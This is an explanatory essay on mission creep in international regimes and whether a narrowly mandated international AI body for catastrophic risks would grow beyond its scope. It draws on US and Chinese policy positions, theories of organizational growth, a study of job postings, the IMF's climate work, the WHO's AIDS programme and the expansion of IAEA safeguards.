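# Mission creep in international regimes with narrow mandates, and whether a catastrophe-only AI body would follow

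## What is mission creep, and what do states fear from an AI body?

Mission creep is the growth of an international body's activity beyond its founding scope. American journalists coined the phrase in 1993 for the UN operation in Somalia, which began by protecting food deliveries and ended in street fighting with a militia. Writers on government now apply it to all kinds of organizations. The phrase is usually a criticism, but it can also be a neutral description, since some growth is what the members wanted.

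Hallas (2026) reported in *Twenty-nation coalition calls for global oversight body on AI* that twenty nations, including Germany and Canada, called for an international body for AI in September 2026, and that the United States abstained. Some advocates would limit such a body's powers to catastrophes in which humans lose control of an advanced AI system or someone uses one to kill on a large scale. Governments that guard their sovereignty, meaning their right to make their own rules at home, doubt that this limit would last. They can point to nuclear inspection, health emergencies, telecommunications and export controls, where states began with a narrow task and later argued over a wider one.

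### How a treaty makes an organization

An international organization normally starts as a treaty that states negotiate and sign. It comes into existence when enough of them have ratified the treaty for it to take effect. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, defines an international organization in its *Draft Articles on Responsibility of International Organizations* as an organization with a founding treaty or similar instrument and its own legal personality. Legal personality means that the organization can sign contracts, own property and be held responsible for its own wrongs, separately from the states that created it. Its mandate is the set of tasks and powers that those states have given it, in the treaty or in later decisions.

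Most organizations divide power among three bodies. All the member states meet in an assembly or conference, often once a year, to settle the budget and the largest questions. Between those meetings, a smaller governing board makes the decisions. Its seats belong to some of the member states, or to directors who each represent a group of them. The secretariat is the permanent staff, who write papers, run programmes and, where the treaty allows, carry out inspections. They have no vote, but they usually know the details better than the delegates do, and they tend to write the first draft of whatever the board decides.

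A regime is the set of rules, and any bodies, by which states govern one subject. It need not include an organization. A group of governments can agree on a list of goods that none of them will sell to certain buyers, meet now and then to revise the list, and leave enforcement to their own customs officers. Export controls work largely this way. This kind of regime can also creep, because the governments can keep adding to the list.

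### Widening and deepening, formal and informal

A regime can grow by widening, which is expansion into a new subject, or by deepening, which means gaining more intrusive powers over its original subject. States can expand it formally, by adopting an amendment or a new treaty through an agreed procedure, or it can expand informally through interpretation, practice, staffing or budgets while the treaty stays the same.

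To see how these combine, suppose six states around an inland sea sign a treaty against oil spills. The treaty creates a commission whose inspectors may check tankers in port and read "the ship's records".

| | Formal expansion | Informal expansion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Widening** | The six states amend the treaty so that the commission also sets fishing quotas. | The secretariat starts issuing standards for crews' working hours, on the reasoning that tired crews cause spills. |
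| **Deepening** | The six states adopt a protocol that lets inspectors board tankers at sea without asking the ship's home country. | Inspectors begin to ask for the captain's private messages as part of "the ship's records", and after some years port officials treat a refusal as a violation. |

Most people who complain of mission creep have in mind something like the standards on working hours, which no government voted for. The reasoning behind those standards is sensible, which makes such growth hard to oppose while it is happening. Boarding ships at sea is far more intrusive, but a state that disliked the idea could have declined to ratify the protocol.

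### Growth that the members approved

Expansion can be informal and still be approved, but the word "creep" blurs this distinction. In April 2025 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, applied the word to the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments in financial trouble and reviews its members' economies. "The IMF has suffered from mission creep," he said (Botros, 2025, *Scott Bessent says the World Bank and IMF need a total overhaul*). He complained that the Fund spent too much of its time and money on climate change, gender and social issues.

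In July 2021 IMF staff put a climate strategy before the Executive Board, whose 24 chairs together represent the whole membership. According to the IMF (2021), the directors "broadly agreed" that the Fund had a role to play "within its mandate" wherever climate change was "macro-critical", the Fund's term for a matter important enough to affect a country's economic stability. They took note of a proposal for 95 additional posts and left the funding to the budget discussion. Some stressed that reviews of a country's policies for cutting emissions would be voluntary, and a few warned against attaching climate conditions to loans. The IMF's *Executive Board Minutes 21/73-1* (2022) list the American director as present and record a remark by the chair, Kristalina Georgieva, that every director's written statement had recognised the Fund's role.

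So Bessent was objecting to growth that the members had accepted, apparently including his own country. He still had some grounds to object, because when a board widens a body's work by reading its mandate generously, no parliament votes on the change, and a government elected later inherits a policy it may dislike. "Macro-critical" is also a loose test, since most large social problems affect an economy sooner or later. But a complaint of this kind is about a decision the members made, rather than officials acting without their approval, and the ordinary remedy is to win the next vote on the board.

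### A body for catastrophes only

A detailed version of the catastrophe-only idea came from Geneva in July 2026. In *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks*, a paper for the ICT4Peace Foundation, Stauffacher (2026) argued that the usual mistake is trying to govern "AI" as a whole. He proposed three layers of governance, only one of which would be binding.

The binding core would cover loss of human control over the most advanced systems and the misuse of advanced AI for biological, cyber or military harm. It would apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computation, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single arithmetic steps. Stauffacher put this threshold at 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP and also required that a model's demonstrated capability be well beyond the earlier state of the art. By comparison, the European Union's AI Act presumes a systemic risk at 10²⁵ FLOP.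 Outside the core, he proposed voluntary technical cooperation, such as shared methods of testing models and common formats for reporting incidents. Each state would keep control of everything else, including rules on content, data and deployment, and industrial strategy.

Stauffacher saw the danger of creep. He wrote that the threshold must be tightly scoped so that it "does not become a vehicle for broader regulatory ambitions", and his last recommendation is to resist any expansion of the core. He offered no voting rule or court to enforce this, so the design depends on restraint. It also creates no new organization. An existing UN scientific panel would review the threshold on a fixed schedule, and he doesn't specify who would inspect data centres. His proposal is closer to a regime than to an agency, and a government could not learn from the paper how much power it would be handing over.

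Stauffacher's precedent is banking. He says that after the 2008 crisis, governments agreed on common rules only for the few banks large and entangled enough to drag down others around the world, and each country went on regulating its other banks as it saw fit. International banking rules are broader than he describes. The Basel Committee, the group of central banks and supervisors that wrote those common rules, also sets capital and liquidity standards for internationally active banks in general, and many countries apply them to purely domestic banks as well. The committee's standards also have no legal force of their own, whereas Stauffacher wants a binding instrument.

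### The American objection

The United States set out its distrust under the heading "Counter Chinese Influence in International Governance Bodies" in *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House issued in July 2025. The full text, reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), names the UN, the OECD, the G7, the G20, the International Telecommunication Union and ICANN, which coordinates the internet's system of names. The White House complained that too many of their efforts on AI had "advocated for burdensome regulations" or for vague codes of conduct that pushed "cultural agendas" at odds with American values. It said others had been influenced by Chinese companies that wanted to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. Most of what these bodies had produced on AI was voluntary, so the White House was objecting to more than legally binding rules.

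Two months later Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, made the argument at the UN Security Council. "We totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control," he said, according to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025). He also rejected global governance of AI, and said a good future would come instead from free citizens, cooperating statesmen and the "independence and sovereignty of nations". He argued that broad over-regulation encourages centralization and raises the danger that someone will use AI for "tyranny and conquest". In February 2026 he repeated the point at a summit in New Delhi, where Common Dreams quoted him as saying "we totally reject global governance of AI".

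Kratsios's warning of 23 September 2026 comes closest to a fear of mission creep in the strict sense. France had convened the Security Council's first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (Center on International Cooperation, 2026) gives France's rationale that AI makes dangerous biological, chemical and cyber expertise easier to obtain, which would bring the technology within the Council's purview. Kratsios replied that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The Council can bind every UN member, and its founders in 1945 had armies in mind. Even if France's reasoning is right, as it may well be, it would still extend an old mandate to a new subject without any amendment.

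When the Trump administration announced in January 2026 that it would leave 66 international bodies, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that a framework for peace had "morphed into a sprawling architecture of global governance" (Dawan Africa, 2026). Both parties have shown this reluctance. Devex, a news site on international development, reported in 2024 that the Biden administration was resisting a central role for the UN in governing AI.

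It matters whether Washington fears that a narrow body would grow or rejects even a narrow one. Kratsios's 2025 speech suggests rejection, because he listed "so-called existential risk" among the ideological fixations that endanger progress. A promise to limit the body's scope can't win over a government that regards existential risk as a delusion. But American practice is less absolute. The Action Plan orders tests of frontier models for cyber risks and for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, risks that overlap heavily with Stauffacher's binding core. In June 2026 a State Department official, Jacob Helberg, described continuing talks with allies on coordinated responses to certain security threats, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026). The Center on International Cooperation also counts a narrow US–China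 deal on AI incidents among the developments of that September. So there is room for an agreement on extreme risks, though perhaps not for an international body to run it.

### China's use of the same word

China also invokes sovereignty but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about the UN. As summarised in PYMNTS's *US and China Chart Diverging Paths in Global AI Action Plans*, its AI plan of July 2025 calls for "respect for national sovereignty" and a framework anchored in the UN. At the Security Council that September, Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu supported the UN "playing a central role in global AI governance" and recalled China's proposal for a global AI cooperation organization. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) found the position unchanged a year later.

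China and the United States see different threats to sovereignty. In his speech, Ma attacked decoupling, severed supply chains and "overstretching the concept of national security", which is how Beijing describes American controls on chips. China fears another state that can withhold technology, and the UN looks like protection because China has a veto in the Security Council and many friends in the General Assembly. The United States sees the international body itself as the threat. Kratsios offered allies "sovereign AI ecosystems" built with American technology, which Beijing would call dependence.

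A state can accept a UN role without accepting inspectors. In his speech, Ma spoke of norms and standards "based on broad consensus", which lets any large state block what it dislikes, and he did not offer foreigners access to Chinese laboratories.

### Speech, the economy and the power to refuse

Rubio accused some of the 66 organizations of threatening American "sovereignty, freedoms, and general prosperity" (Michigan Public, 2026). Applied to AI, the phrase combines three fears that require different evidence.

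The fear about freedom is that a body created to stop catastrophes would end up deciding what AI systems may say. American officials have a domestic example in mind, the guide to managing AI risk from the US standards agency, NIST. The Action Plan directs NIST to remove the guide's references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. In the administration's view, the guide had already moved beyond risk into opinion. Speakers at the 2025 Council meeting gave the worry some support, and although they cannot bind states themselves, the Council can. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the International AI Safety Report, put disinformation campaigns in the same category of malicious use as chemical and biological weapons. Secretary-General António Guterres called for safeguards "to prevent AI systems from spreading disinformation".

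Prosperity is a harder case, because an AI body would have some economic effects from the start. Even if its purpose is narrow, a rule that delays the training of a model above 10²⁶ FLOP delays a very expensive commercial product. Stauffacher insists that no binding regime will win broad support unless the same deal gives poorer countries access to the technology, through pooled computing power and publicly funded open models. That would make development finance part of the founding deal. Mission creep would begin if a body with powers over extreme risks went beyond that deal to steer prices, investment or industrial policy.

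The fear of losing the power to refuse is about consent, whatever the subject. An AI body that dealt only with catastrophic risks could still raise this fear if it gained the right to enter data centres over a government's protest. Expanding into several new subjects need not raise it, as long as each state remains free to stay out. A government with this fear would find little reassurance in a treaty's list of forbidden topics, and would look first at the voting rules and the terms for leaving.

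## Why do international bodies grow beyond their mandates?

Whether voting rules would protect a state depends partly on who pushes a body to grow. Political scientists have variously attributed this growth to the problems a body works on, the professional outlook of its staff, and governments' weak control over the officials they hire. These explanations lead to different forecasts of where a body will grow and what would stop it.

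### Spillover, culture and delegation

Ernst Haas, an American political scientist who studied the European Coal and Steel Community in the 1950s, argued that international bodies grow because solving one problem exposes the next. He called this process spillover. For example, after six governments created a common market in coal and steel, national railway rates could still distort it, so there was a case for common transport rules too. Haas did not think spillover was automatic, since officials and interest groups had to see the advantage and press for it. If spillover is the main cause of growth, a body should expand into subjects closely related to its own, whoever its members are, and should keep the new work for as long as the problem lasts.

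Michael Barnett and Martha Finnemore argued in 1999 that the staff of international organizations have purposes of their own. In *Synthesizing Rationalist and Constructivist Approaches to International Organizations*, Cortell and Peterson compare this view with its rivals and trace those purposes to professional training. Officials who trained in the same field share ideas about good policy. They may come to see themselves first as guardians of world health or free trade, and only second as employees of governments. They then take on new tasks because they believe the mandate requires it, even if no state has asked them to.

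The same culture can also hold a body back. The staff of the World Health Organization (WHO) are largely doctors and public health experts, and Cortell and Peterson found that they had sometimes expanded the organization's work and sometimes limited it. In 1970 the staff issued guidelines on quality control in drug manufacturing although the United States objected. They also spent years on a code for marketing breast-milk substitutes, which the WHO's assembly passed in 1981 over the Reagan administration's opposition. Yet in 1983 the director-general, Halfdan Mahler, warned developing countries not to let the organization be "lured astray into fields beyond our constitutional competence", because he feared that political quarrels would destroy it.

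Delegation theory treats states as principals who hire an agent, the secretariat, to do a job. It assumes that the secretariat wants a bigger budget and more influence, and knows more about the work than the states do. States can respond with detailed rules, careful hiring, reporting duties and rival bodies that check one another, but all of these take effort. The legal scholar Andrew Guzman has argued that states fear losing control so much that they delegate too little.

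Cortell and Peterson argue that how far an international body's staff can go depends on whether the treaty lets them act without prior approval and how many states must agree to stop them. Staff have the most freedom where they enjoy wide discretion and members decide by consensus. Consensus lets any state block a new power, but it also lets a state that likes what the staff have already done block a correction, which is a problem for governments that rely on consensus for protection. Where a few members hold most of the votes, staff can't act alone for long, though they have fewer governments to persuade. The WHO's assembly decides by majority, and its staff got their way on drugs and breast-milk substitutes only by allying with two-thirds of the members.

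| Explanation | What starts the growth | Where the body grows | What would reverse it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spillover | A problem that the existing powers cannot solve | Neighbouring subjects | The problem goes away |
| Bureaucratic culture | The staff's professional beliefs | Wherever the profession sees a duty | New staff, or a change of professional opinion |
| Delegation | The staff's interest in money, posts and influence | Wherever states reward growth or cannot stop it | States cut funds, tighten the rules or move the work elsewhere |

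### Narrow bodies have stayed narrow on paper

Bodies with a narrow purpose rarely widen their formal responsibilities. Hooghe, Lenz and Marks (2019), in *A Theory of International Organization*, followed 76 organizations from 1950 to 2010. They used eight legal, financial and organizational indicators to determine which of 25 policy fields, such as trade, health or migration, each organization was responsible for each year. They also read the founding documents to see how precisely states had defined each organization's purpose. The 32 organizations with open-ended purposes, among them the European Union and the Andean Community, added an average of 6.2 policies between their founding and 2010. The 44 with a specific task added about one.

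Their explanation is that states accept an open-ended contract only with partners they broadly trust. The median general-purpose organization had ten members, usually neighbours with related cultures and political systems. Such states expect new problems and provide for them. Article 352 of the EU's treaty, for example, lets the member governments, acting unanimously, adopt measures that the treaties do not otherwise authorize. The median task-specific organization had 110 members with little in common, and they could cooperate because they knew from the contract what they were agreeing to. Lenz, Ceka and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering cooperation*, proposed that the founding contract affects delegation in a similar way, with open-ended bodies gaining more authority over time.

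This is encouraging for a catastrophe-only AI body, which would have a precise purpose and, its supporters hope, a worldwide membership. But counting policy fields misses any growth in a body's powers within a field. An inspectorate could gain the right to enter any building in a country and still be counted as covering one field. Hooghe and colleagues also allow that a task-specific body may widen if its problem spreads into new areas, as AI plausibly could.

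The indicators also miss informal expansion, because they record only what states have written down or set up on a lasting basis. A secretariat can move a hundred people from one subject to another without changing any of that, so detecting such a shift requires looking at what its staff work on. By these indicators, the scope of the WHO and of UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, hardly changes over decades.

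### What the job postings reveal

*The Scope Expansion of International Organizations*, by Qi Liu, uses 630,500 job advertisements from 234 organizations, covering 2007 to 2024, to study what these organizations do. Each advertisement lists the tasks a new employee will carry out, and internal rules tie staff to the duties described. Managers write the advertisements for applicants rather than for governments, so they have little reason to embellish, and personnel officers told Liu that misleading advertisements bring in the wrong people. Member states approve budgets and headcounts but seldom look at individual job descriptions. Because many contracts are short, recent hires give a fair picture of the whole staff.

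Liu sorted 3,106 postings by hand and used them to train a language model, which classified the rest into 26 policy subjects and general administration. A job that covers three subjects counts as one-third of a job in each. The averages show that UNESCO advertised less and less work on education, while the Asian Development Bank moved from poverty reduction toward climate. At the International Atomic Energy Agency, only about 60 percent of the posted work concerns energy, with much of the rest in health, environment and agriculture. Not all of this is mission creep, because the agency's mandate under its statute has always included spreading the benefits of atomic energy to health and prosperity. That mandate covers breeding crops with radiation, even if the classifier counts the work as agriculture.

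To find out what causes such shifts, Liu used a difference-in-differences design, which compares how two groups change over the same period. Suppose that after some event the exposed bodies raise their share of AI work from 5 to 20 percent, while bodies with no connection to the event go from 1 to 3 percent. The exposed bodies gained 15 points and the unconnected ones 2, so the estimated effect is 13. The equation behind it is:

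focus(i,t) = α + β · (exposed(i) × after(t)) + γ(i) + δ(t) + ε(i,t)

Here *i* is an organization and *t* is a quarter of a year. The term γ accounts for lasting differences between organizations, δ accounts for whatever affected all of them in a given quarter, ε is the unexplained remainder, and β is the effect. The method assumes that both groups would have followed parallel trends without the event.

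Liu used two events, the Paris climate negotiations of 2015 and the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Liu left out bodies whose core work was already the subject in question, climate change or AI, and split the exposed bodies by whether their leading member, the one with the largest economy, gave the subject priority. A state counted as doing so if it talked more about the subject in its UN General Assembly speeches after the event.

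After ChatGPT's release, bodies whose leading member had given AI priority increased their focus on AI and telecommunications by 23.7 percentage points relative to the unconnected bodies. The other exposed bodies showed no significant change. Around the Paris talks, the corresponding increase in climate work was 27.5 percent of new employees' time, or about 121 extra climate hires in each of 43 organizations. Liu used Donald Trump's election in November 2016 to test whether focus also contracts. Over the following year, development organizations in which the United States was the largest economy cut their climate focus by 26 points compared with bodies led by other states. Across all American-led organizations, the drop was under 9 points and not statistically significant.

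Spillover does not easily explain this pattern, since climate change was just as real for the bodies that never took it up, and it continued after November 2016. Professional culture alone doesn't explain the pattern either. Liu concludes that officials take the initiative but choose subjects that will please their organization's most powerful member, because that member's attention brings money, standing and interesting work.

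Liu matched the postings of 90 organizations with 342,812 records of earmarked contributions, which donors restrict to one purpose. More earmarked climate money did not predict more climate work one, two or three years later, which counts against the idea that donors simply buy the expansion. The finding does not show that officials acted without approval, because governments can also steer an organization through a board decision or a conversation with its director.

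### How far to trust the result

The AI test is weaker evidence than its headline figure of 23.7 points suggests. AI made up well under one percent of posted work across all bodies, so Liu had to combine it with telecommunications, and much of the 23.7 points is probably ordinary digital work. Nearly all of the 48 organizations in the group that expanded are European, and most are agencies of the European Union, which was writing its AI Act and other digital laws at the time. Removing the European Commission did not change the result, but the remaining agencies are subject to the same laws. The EU also has an open-ended contract, so Hooghe and colleagues would expect it to expand anyway.

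The United States, China and Indonesia all mentioned AI in their speeches, but Liu classified them by hand as not prioritizing global AI governance. That is a fair reading of American policy, but it determines which group the UN, the World Bank and the IMF fall into. When Liu repeated the test without comparison bodies, the immediate jump was about 21 points. It was about 11 points and no longer statistically significant if the count began a quarter later. The postings end in early 2024, too soon to show whether the change lasted.

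The climate results also have problems. The unconnected group in the Paris test contained only four organizations, one of them a commission on missing persons. No effect appeared among bodies whose leading member had not given climate priority, but that estimate is very imprecise, and the data may have been too limited to detect one. Economic size is a rough guide to which member leads. By that measure, the United States leads the Asian Development Bank, although Liu elsewhere describes how Japan has shaped the bank's policies, including on climate.

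The WHO's drug guidelines and breast-milk code fit the theory less well, because the organization, in which each member has one vote, expanded against the wishes of its largest contributor. Liu could not test the effect of voting rules, because dividing the organizations by voting rule left too few in each group. The safest reading is that a dominant member's interest makes informal expansion much more likely, and that a large majority of smaller states can sometimes have the same effect.

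### The IMF's climate work

Liu's interviews with current and former officials suggest how the IMF arrived at the climate strategy its directors accepted in 2021. In the 2000s few countries needed to borrow, and the managing director, Dominique Strauss-Kahn, spoke of the need to "keep the IMF relevant". Senior officials promoted work on trade and oil, and later on climate and health. The Fund also expanded its work on gender and social spending, and created a trust to lend for long-term risks such as climate change.

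None of this required an amendment. A former senior official told Liu that the mandate had stayed the same while the definition of "macro-critical" kept changing. New subjects displaced old ones, and one interviewee complained that climate economists were filling posts that would once have gone to traditional macroeconomists.

American unease about the IMF's climate work began before Trump's return. In September 2023 Jay Shambaugh, an under secretary in Joe Biden's Treasury, said that "the IMF should not be experts on climate issues". The Fund's Independent Evaluation Office then reviewed how the Fund had applied its mandate, and the Executive Board discussed the office's report in June 2024. Liu connects that review with the American warnings. Bessent attacked the Fund ten months later, under Trump, so two administrations with opposite views of climate policy had made much the same complaint.

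Liu interprets this as overshooting by staff, who correctly saw that Washington cared about climate but did more than it wanted from this institution, given that it could also use the World Bank and other channels. The account is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because both American approval and American irritation would support it. Liu also describes such growth as lacking explicit authorization from states, which does not fit the directors' broad agreement in 2021. More likely, the staff proposed the climate work, the directors accepted a general principle, and some of their governments disliked the scale of what followed.

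### How the WHO lost its AIDS programme

International bodies also shrink. In 1986 the WHO formed an AIDS programme, soon known as the Global Programme on AIDS. By January 1990 it was working in 123 countries, according to Human Rights Watch. *Disease in a Debt Crisis*, a history of the WHO's dealings with the World Bank, describes the programme's rise and fall. The programme relied largely on donors' voluntary contributions and answered only to the director-general. Under its first head, Jonathan Mann, it treated AIDS as a matter of human rights as well as medicine.

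The WHO then tried to take charge of other organizations' AIDS work. A plan from the late 1980s required all AIDS work by governments, international bodies and private groups to be consistent with the WHO's strategy. It also made the WHO the sole gatekeeper between donors and the countries that needed money. Michael Merson, who succeeded Mann, thought that deep cuts in American contributions to the UN were a major reason for this attempt to gain control, an explanation that fits delegation theory. The World Bank warned in October 1987 that donors might feel inhibited, and it later financed its own large projects in Brazil and India, which *Disease in a Debt Crisis* puts at $109 million and $84 million.

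Mann resigned in 1990 after falling out with a new director-general, Hiroshi Nakajima, and the programme had trouble keeping its donors. Patricia Fleming, who directed the White House AIDS office, later listed the criticisms in *UNAIDS Presentation by Patricia Fleming* (1996). Critics said the WHO had done too little at the grass roots and concentrated too narrowly on surveillance, medical problems and vaccines. Other UN agencies had moved into education and condom distribution, and were competing with the WHO for funds. After an external review in 1992, the World Health Assembly and the UN's Economic and Social Council passed resolutions that led to a joint programme, UNAIDS, which opened in 1996 with the WHO as one of six sponsors. The United States gave the change its "full support" and paid about $18 million of UNAIDS's $60 million annual budget.

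This differs from the contraction that Liu measured after the 2016 election, because American interest in AIDS had not faded. Washington and other donors had lost confidence in the WHO and moved the lead role to a body they preferred. AIDS was also plainly within the WHO's mandate, so what the WHO gave up was a claim to authority over other donors and agencies.

International work on AIDS did not become narrower either. Fleming complained that the WHO had been too medical, and UNAIDS began with a wider brief that included education and the status of women. Donors and partner agencies later accused the UNAIDS secretariat of "mission drift" too, as Devex reported in *As resources for HIV dwindle, tensions grow at UNAIDS*. After American aid cuts, the UN proposed closing UNAIDS in 2026. It was already planning to shed 55 percent of its staff, according to NDTV's *UN Proposes Closing UNAIDS In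 2026 As Funding Cuts Bite*. Donors can clearly shrink a secretariat, but in the 1990s they did so by creating another, UNAIDS.

### Who would push an AI body to grow?

On Haas's account, international bodies can grow beyond their mandates without anyone planning it. Suppose an AI body may inspect only training runs above a compute threshold. Sooner or later someone will build a dangerous model below that threshold, and lowering it or creating a register of chips will begin to look like part of the body's original job. Member states and staff would be responding to a real gap in the treaty that their goodwill could not close.

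Barnett and Finnemore's argument implies that recruitment matters. Specialists in weapons and computer security would probably read "catastrophe" narrowly, while people trained in media, labour or discrimination might read it much more broadly. A government worried about the broader reading should care who writes the job descriptions, but if Liu is right about how states behave, it will be tempted to ignore the matter.

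Delegation theory suggests that the managers of a body that exists to prevent catastrophes would have good reason to look for other useful work in quiet years. The body would have little to show when no catastrophe occurred, much as the IMF had little to do when few countries wanted loans. If the treaty gave the managers wide discretion and required consensus to overrule them, they would also be able to take on that work.

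Liu's results, despite their weaknesses, also suggest which governments should worry most about mission creep. The largest economy in a worldwide AI body would be the United States if it joined, and probably China if it did not. Staff looking for support would lean toward that government's concerns, so an American administration inside the body would have some protection against informal growth it disliked, though less if every state had one vote. Smaller states would have more reason to worry, because the secretariat's work could drift toward a great power's priorities without any change to the treaty they had ratified.

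## How did the IAEA come to search for undeclared nuclear activity and work on nuclear security?

Proposals to inspect AI often use the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as a model. Governments that fear mission creep can cite it too, but its mandate was broad from the start. Its founding treaty, the Statute, took effect in July 1957, and the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) reprints it in full. The agency's general aim is to spread the benefits of atomic energy, and Article III allows it to help members with research and electric power, set safety standards, and run safeguards, which are checks that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons.

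The drafters protected sovereignty mainly by requiring consent. Article XII gives inspectors access "at all times to all places and data and to any person" dealing with safeguarded items, but it covers only projects that the agency assists and arrangements whose parties have asked for safeguards. The safety standards bind on similar terms. In all its work the agency must also observe "the sovereign rights of States", subject to the Statute and to any agreement that a state has signed with it.

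An amendment to the Statute needs a two-thirds vote in the General Conference, the agency's assembly, and then acceptance by two-thirds of the members. It then binds all members, though one that objects may leave. The only amendments to have taken effect concern seats on the 35-member Board of Governors. The list of the agency's functions has therefore stayed the same since 1957, even though the agency's work has changed a great deal.

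### From single reactors to whole countries

The first safeguards agreements covered particular items, such as a research reactor that one country had sold to another. Inspectors checked that the reactor and its fuel stayed in peaceful use. They had no right to inspect anything else the buyer owned.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, extended inspection from single items to whole countries. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material in peaceful use. A committee open to every IAEA member negotiated a model agreement in 1970 and 1971, which the agency published as INFCIRC/153. Agreements based on it are called comprehensive safeguards agreements. Under these agreements, the state declares its nuclear material, and inspectors compare the declaration with plant records and their own measurements.

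Later disputes concerned paragraph 2 of the model, which gives the agency "the right and the obligation to ensure that safeguards will be applied" to all nuclear material in the state's peaceful activities. During the negotiations, one government proposed that inspections should cover "solely" the material the state had reported. The committee explicitly rejected this, according to former IAEA lawyer Laura Rockwood in *The IAEA’s State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences*.

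For the next twenty years, inspectors worked almost as if the proposal had passed. They visited declared facilities, where routine inspections covered only agreed points. They looked for secret production inside those facilities, especially at research reactors, but not for material elsewhere in the country. Rockwood describes this as a habit rather than a legal limit. Mark Hibbs (2014), in *IAEA Safeguards Development and Russia's National Interest*, goes further, saying that the original safeguards were not designed to find hidden programmes.

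### Iraq and the decisions of 1991 to 1993

After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors given special powers by the UN Security Council found that Iraq, a party to the NPT, had been running a secret nuclear weapons programme. Some of the work took place at Tuwaitha, a complex where IAEA inspectors had regularly checked declared reactor fuel.

The board responded with decisions about particular countries and inspection tools. In September 1991 it asked the director general, Hans Blix, to verify the "correctness and completeness" of South Africa's inventory, meaning that the state had described its declared material accurately and left nothing out. In February 1992 the board reaffirmed that the agency could carry out special inspections, which go beyond routine ones and can include places the state never declared. It also told states to hand over the designs of new plants earlier. When inspectors found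 signs in 1993 that North Korea had under-reported its material, the board called access to more information and places "essential and urgent".

None of this required a new treaty, because the board was announcing how it understood agreements that states had signed years earlier. It recorded its decision on special inspections only in a chairman's summary of the discussion, not in a resolution. But the members were pushing for these changes at least as hard as the staff, since a verification system that had missed Iraq's secret nuclear program was of little use to them.

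The new reading did not always give inspectors access. North Korea refused the special inspection and announced that it would leave the NPT. In September 2025 the General Conference was still urging North Korea to cooperate, and noted that inspectors had not had access there since April 2009.

### What needed new consent

At the end of 1993 the secretariat began Programme 93+2, a plan to strengthen safeguards within two years. The staff divided their proposals into measures that existing agreements allowed and measures they thought might need new legal authority. The IAEA's *The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards Implementation at the State Level* (2013) traces both sets.

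The measures under existing authority included satellite images and environmental sampling, in which inspectors wipe surfaces and test the dust for particles left by enriching uranium or separating plutonium. Rockwood considers it more important that analysts stopped judging each facility separately and began to assess everything they knew about a country together. The board took note of the plan for these measures in June 1995, and the secretariat went ahead with them.

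Members negotiated the Model Additional Protocol to cover the other measures, and the board approved it in May 1997. It applies only in a state that brings its own protocol into force. The state must then report on its whole nuclear industry, from uranium mines to waste, and let inspectors visit any part of it. Inspectors can enter every building on a nuclear site at short notice and can ask to see research that involves no nuclear material. They can visit factories that make sensitive equipment and collect environmental samples outside declared sites. They receive multiple-entry visas, so a government cannot hold up a visit by delaying a visa.

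Under the 1971 model, inspectors mostly track uranium and plutonium, but the protocol also lets them ask to visit a workshop that makes centrifuge parts and has never held any uranium. Hibbs (2012) wrote in *Russia's Safeguards Problem* that the protocol clearly exceeded the agency's existing mandate. The secretariat had apparently concluded much the same, so it asked states for new consent instead of reading the old text more broadly. That counts in its favour, although it had also drawn up the first division between what needed consent and what didn't.

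A state that accepted the protocol could be inspected less in return if the agency found no sign of diversion or undeclared activity anywhere in the country and concluded that all nuclear material there remained in peaceful use. The agency calls this the "broader conclusion". Rockwood gives the example of a power reactor that inspectors would visit once a year instead of four times if they were confident the country had no hidden plant for extracting plutonium.

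### The state-level concept

From 2001 the agency wrote individual inspection plans for countries with the broader conclusion. It later named this method the "state-level concept" and announced plans to extend it to every country with a comprehensive agreement. As the IAEA explained in 2013, analysts first list every technically plausible way the country could obtain material for a bomb. They then rank these paths and choose measures to detect the steps along them. If a country's only nuclear facility is a reactor, one path is to remove spent fuel and extract the plutonium at a secret plant. To detect this, inspectors might take samples at research institutes, where work on the necessary chemistry would leave traces.

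A plan also depends on "state-specific factors", such as a country's nuclear industry, its cooperation with inspectors and the agency's experience there. The information can come from the state, inspections, public sources or other governments, some of which pass on intelligence.

At a board meeting in June 2012, Russia attacked the plan to extend the method. This surprised other members, because Russia has nuclear weapons, is not subject to a comprehensive agreement and had supported earlier reforms. Most of the people Hibbs spoke to in Vienna thought Russia's real quarrel was with the United States, over matters such as missile defence, Libya and Syria. Hibbs also reported a fear in Moscow that the agency might base judgments on intelligence, and that these judgments would later be used to justify American military action.

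Some of the objections were serious regardless of who made them. Russia and a few others worried that staff would apply the state-specific factors subjectively. Russia was also concerned about information that other governments supplied in their own interest, and it complained of double standards, since the agency had treated Iran much more harshly than South Korea for unreported work. Some states suspected that the agency would use the concept to get around the Additional Protocol, extending its access in countries that had declined to grant it by treaty. Russia also wanted the board to approve the concept, while the secretariat maintained that carrying out safeguards was its own job.

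The argument then reopened the question of whether the agency may look for undeclared material in a country that has no Additional Protocol, which Rockwood thought the board had settled twenty years earlier. She had handled safeguards law at the IAEA before retiring in 2013, so she was defending a position she had helped to build. She based her case on the wording of paragraph 2, the proposal that its drafters rejected, and the board's decisions from 1991 to 1993. In her view, the comprehensive agreement gives the agency the authority to check that a country's declarations are complete, and the protocol adds better tools for doing so. Some critics would let inspectors follow up signs of secret work but not look for them. She replied that people seldom find what they do not look for.

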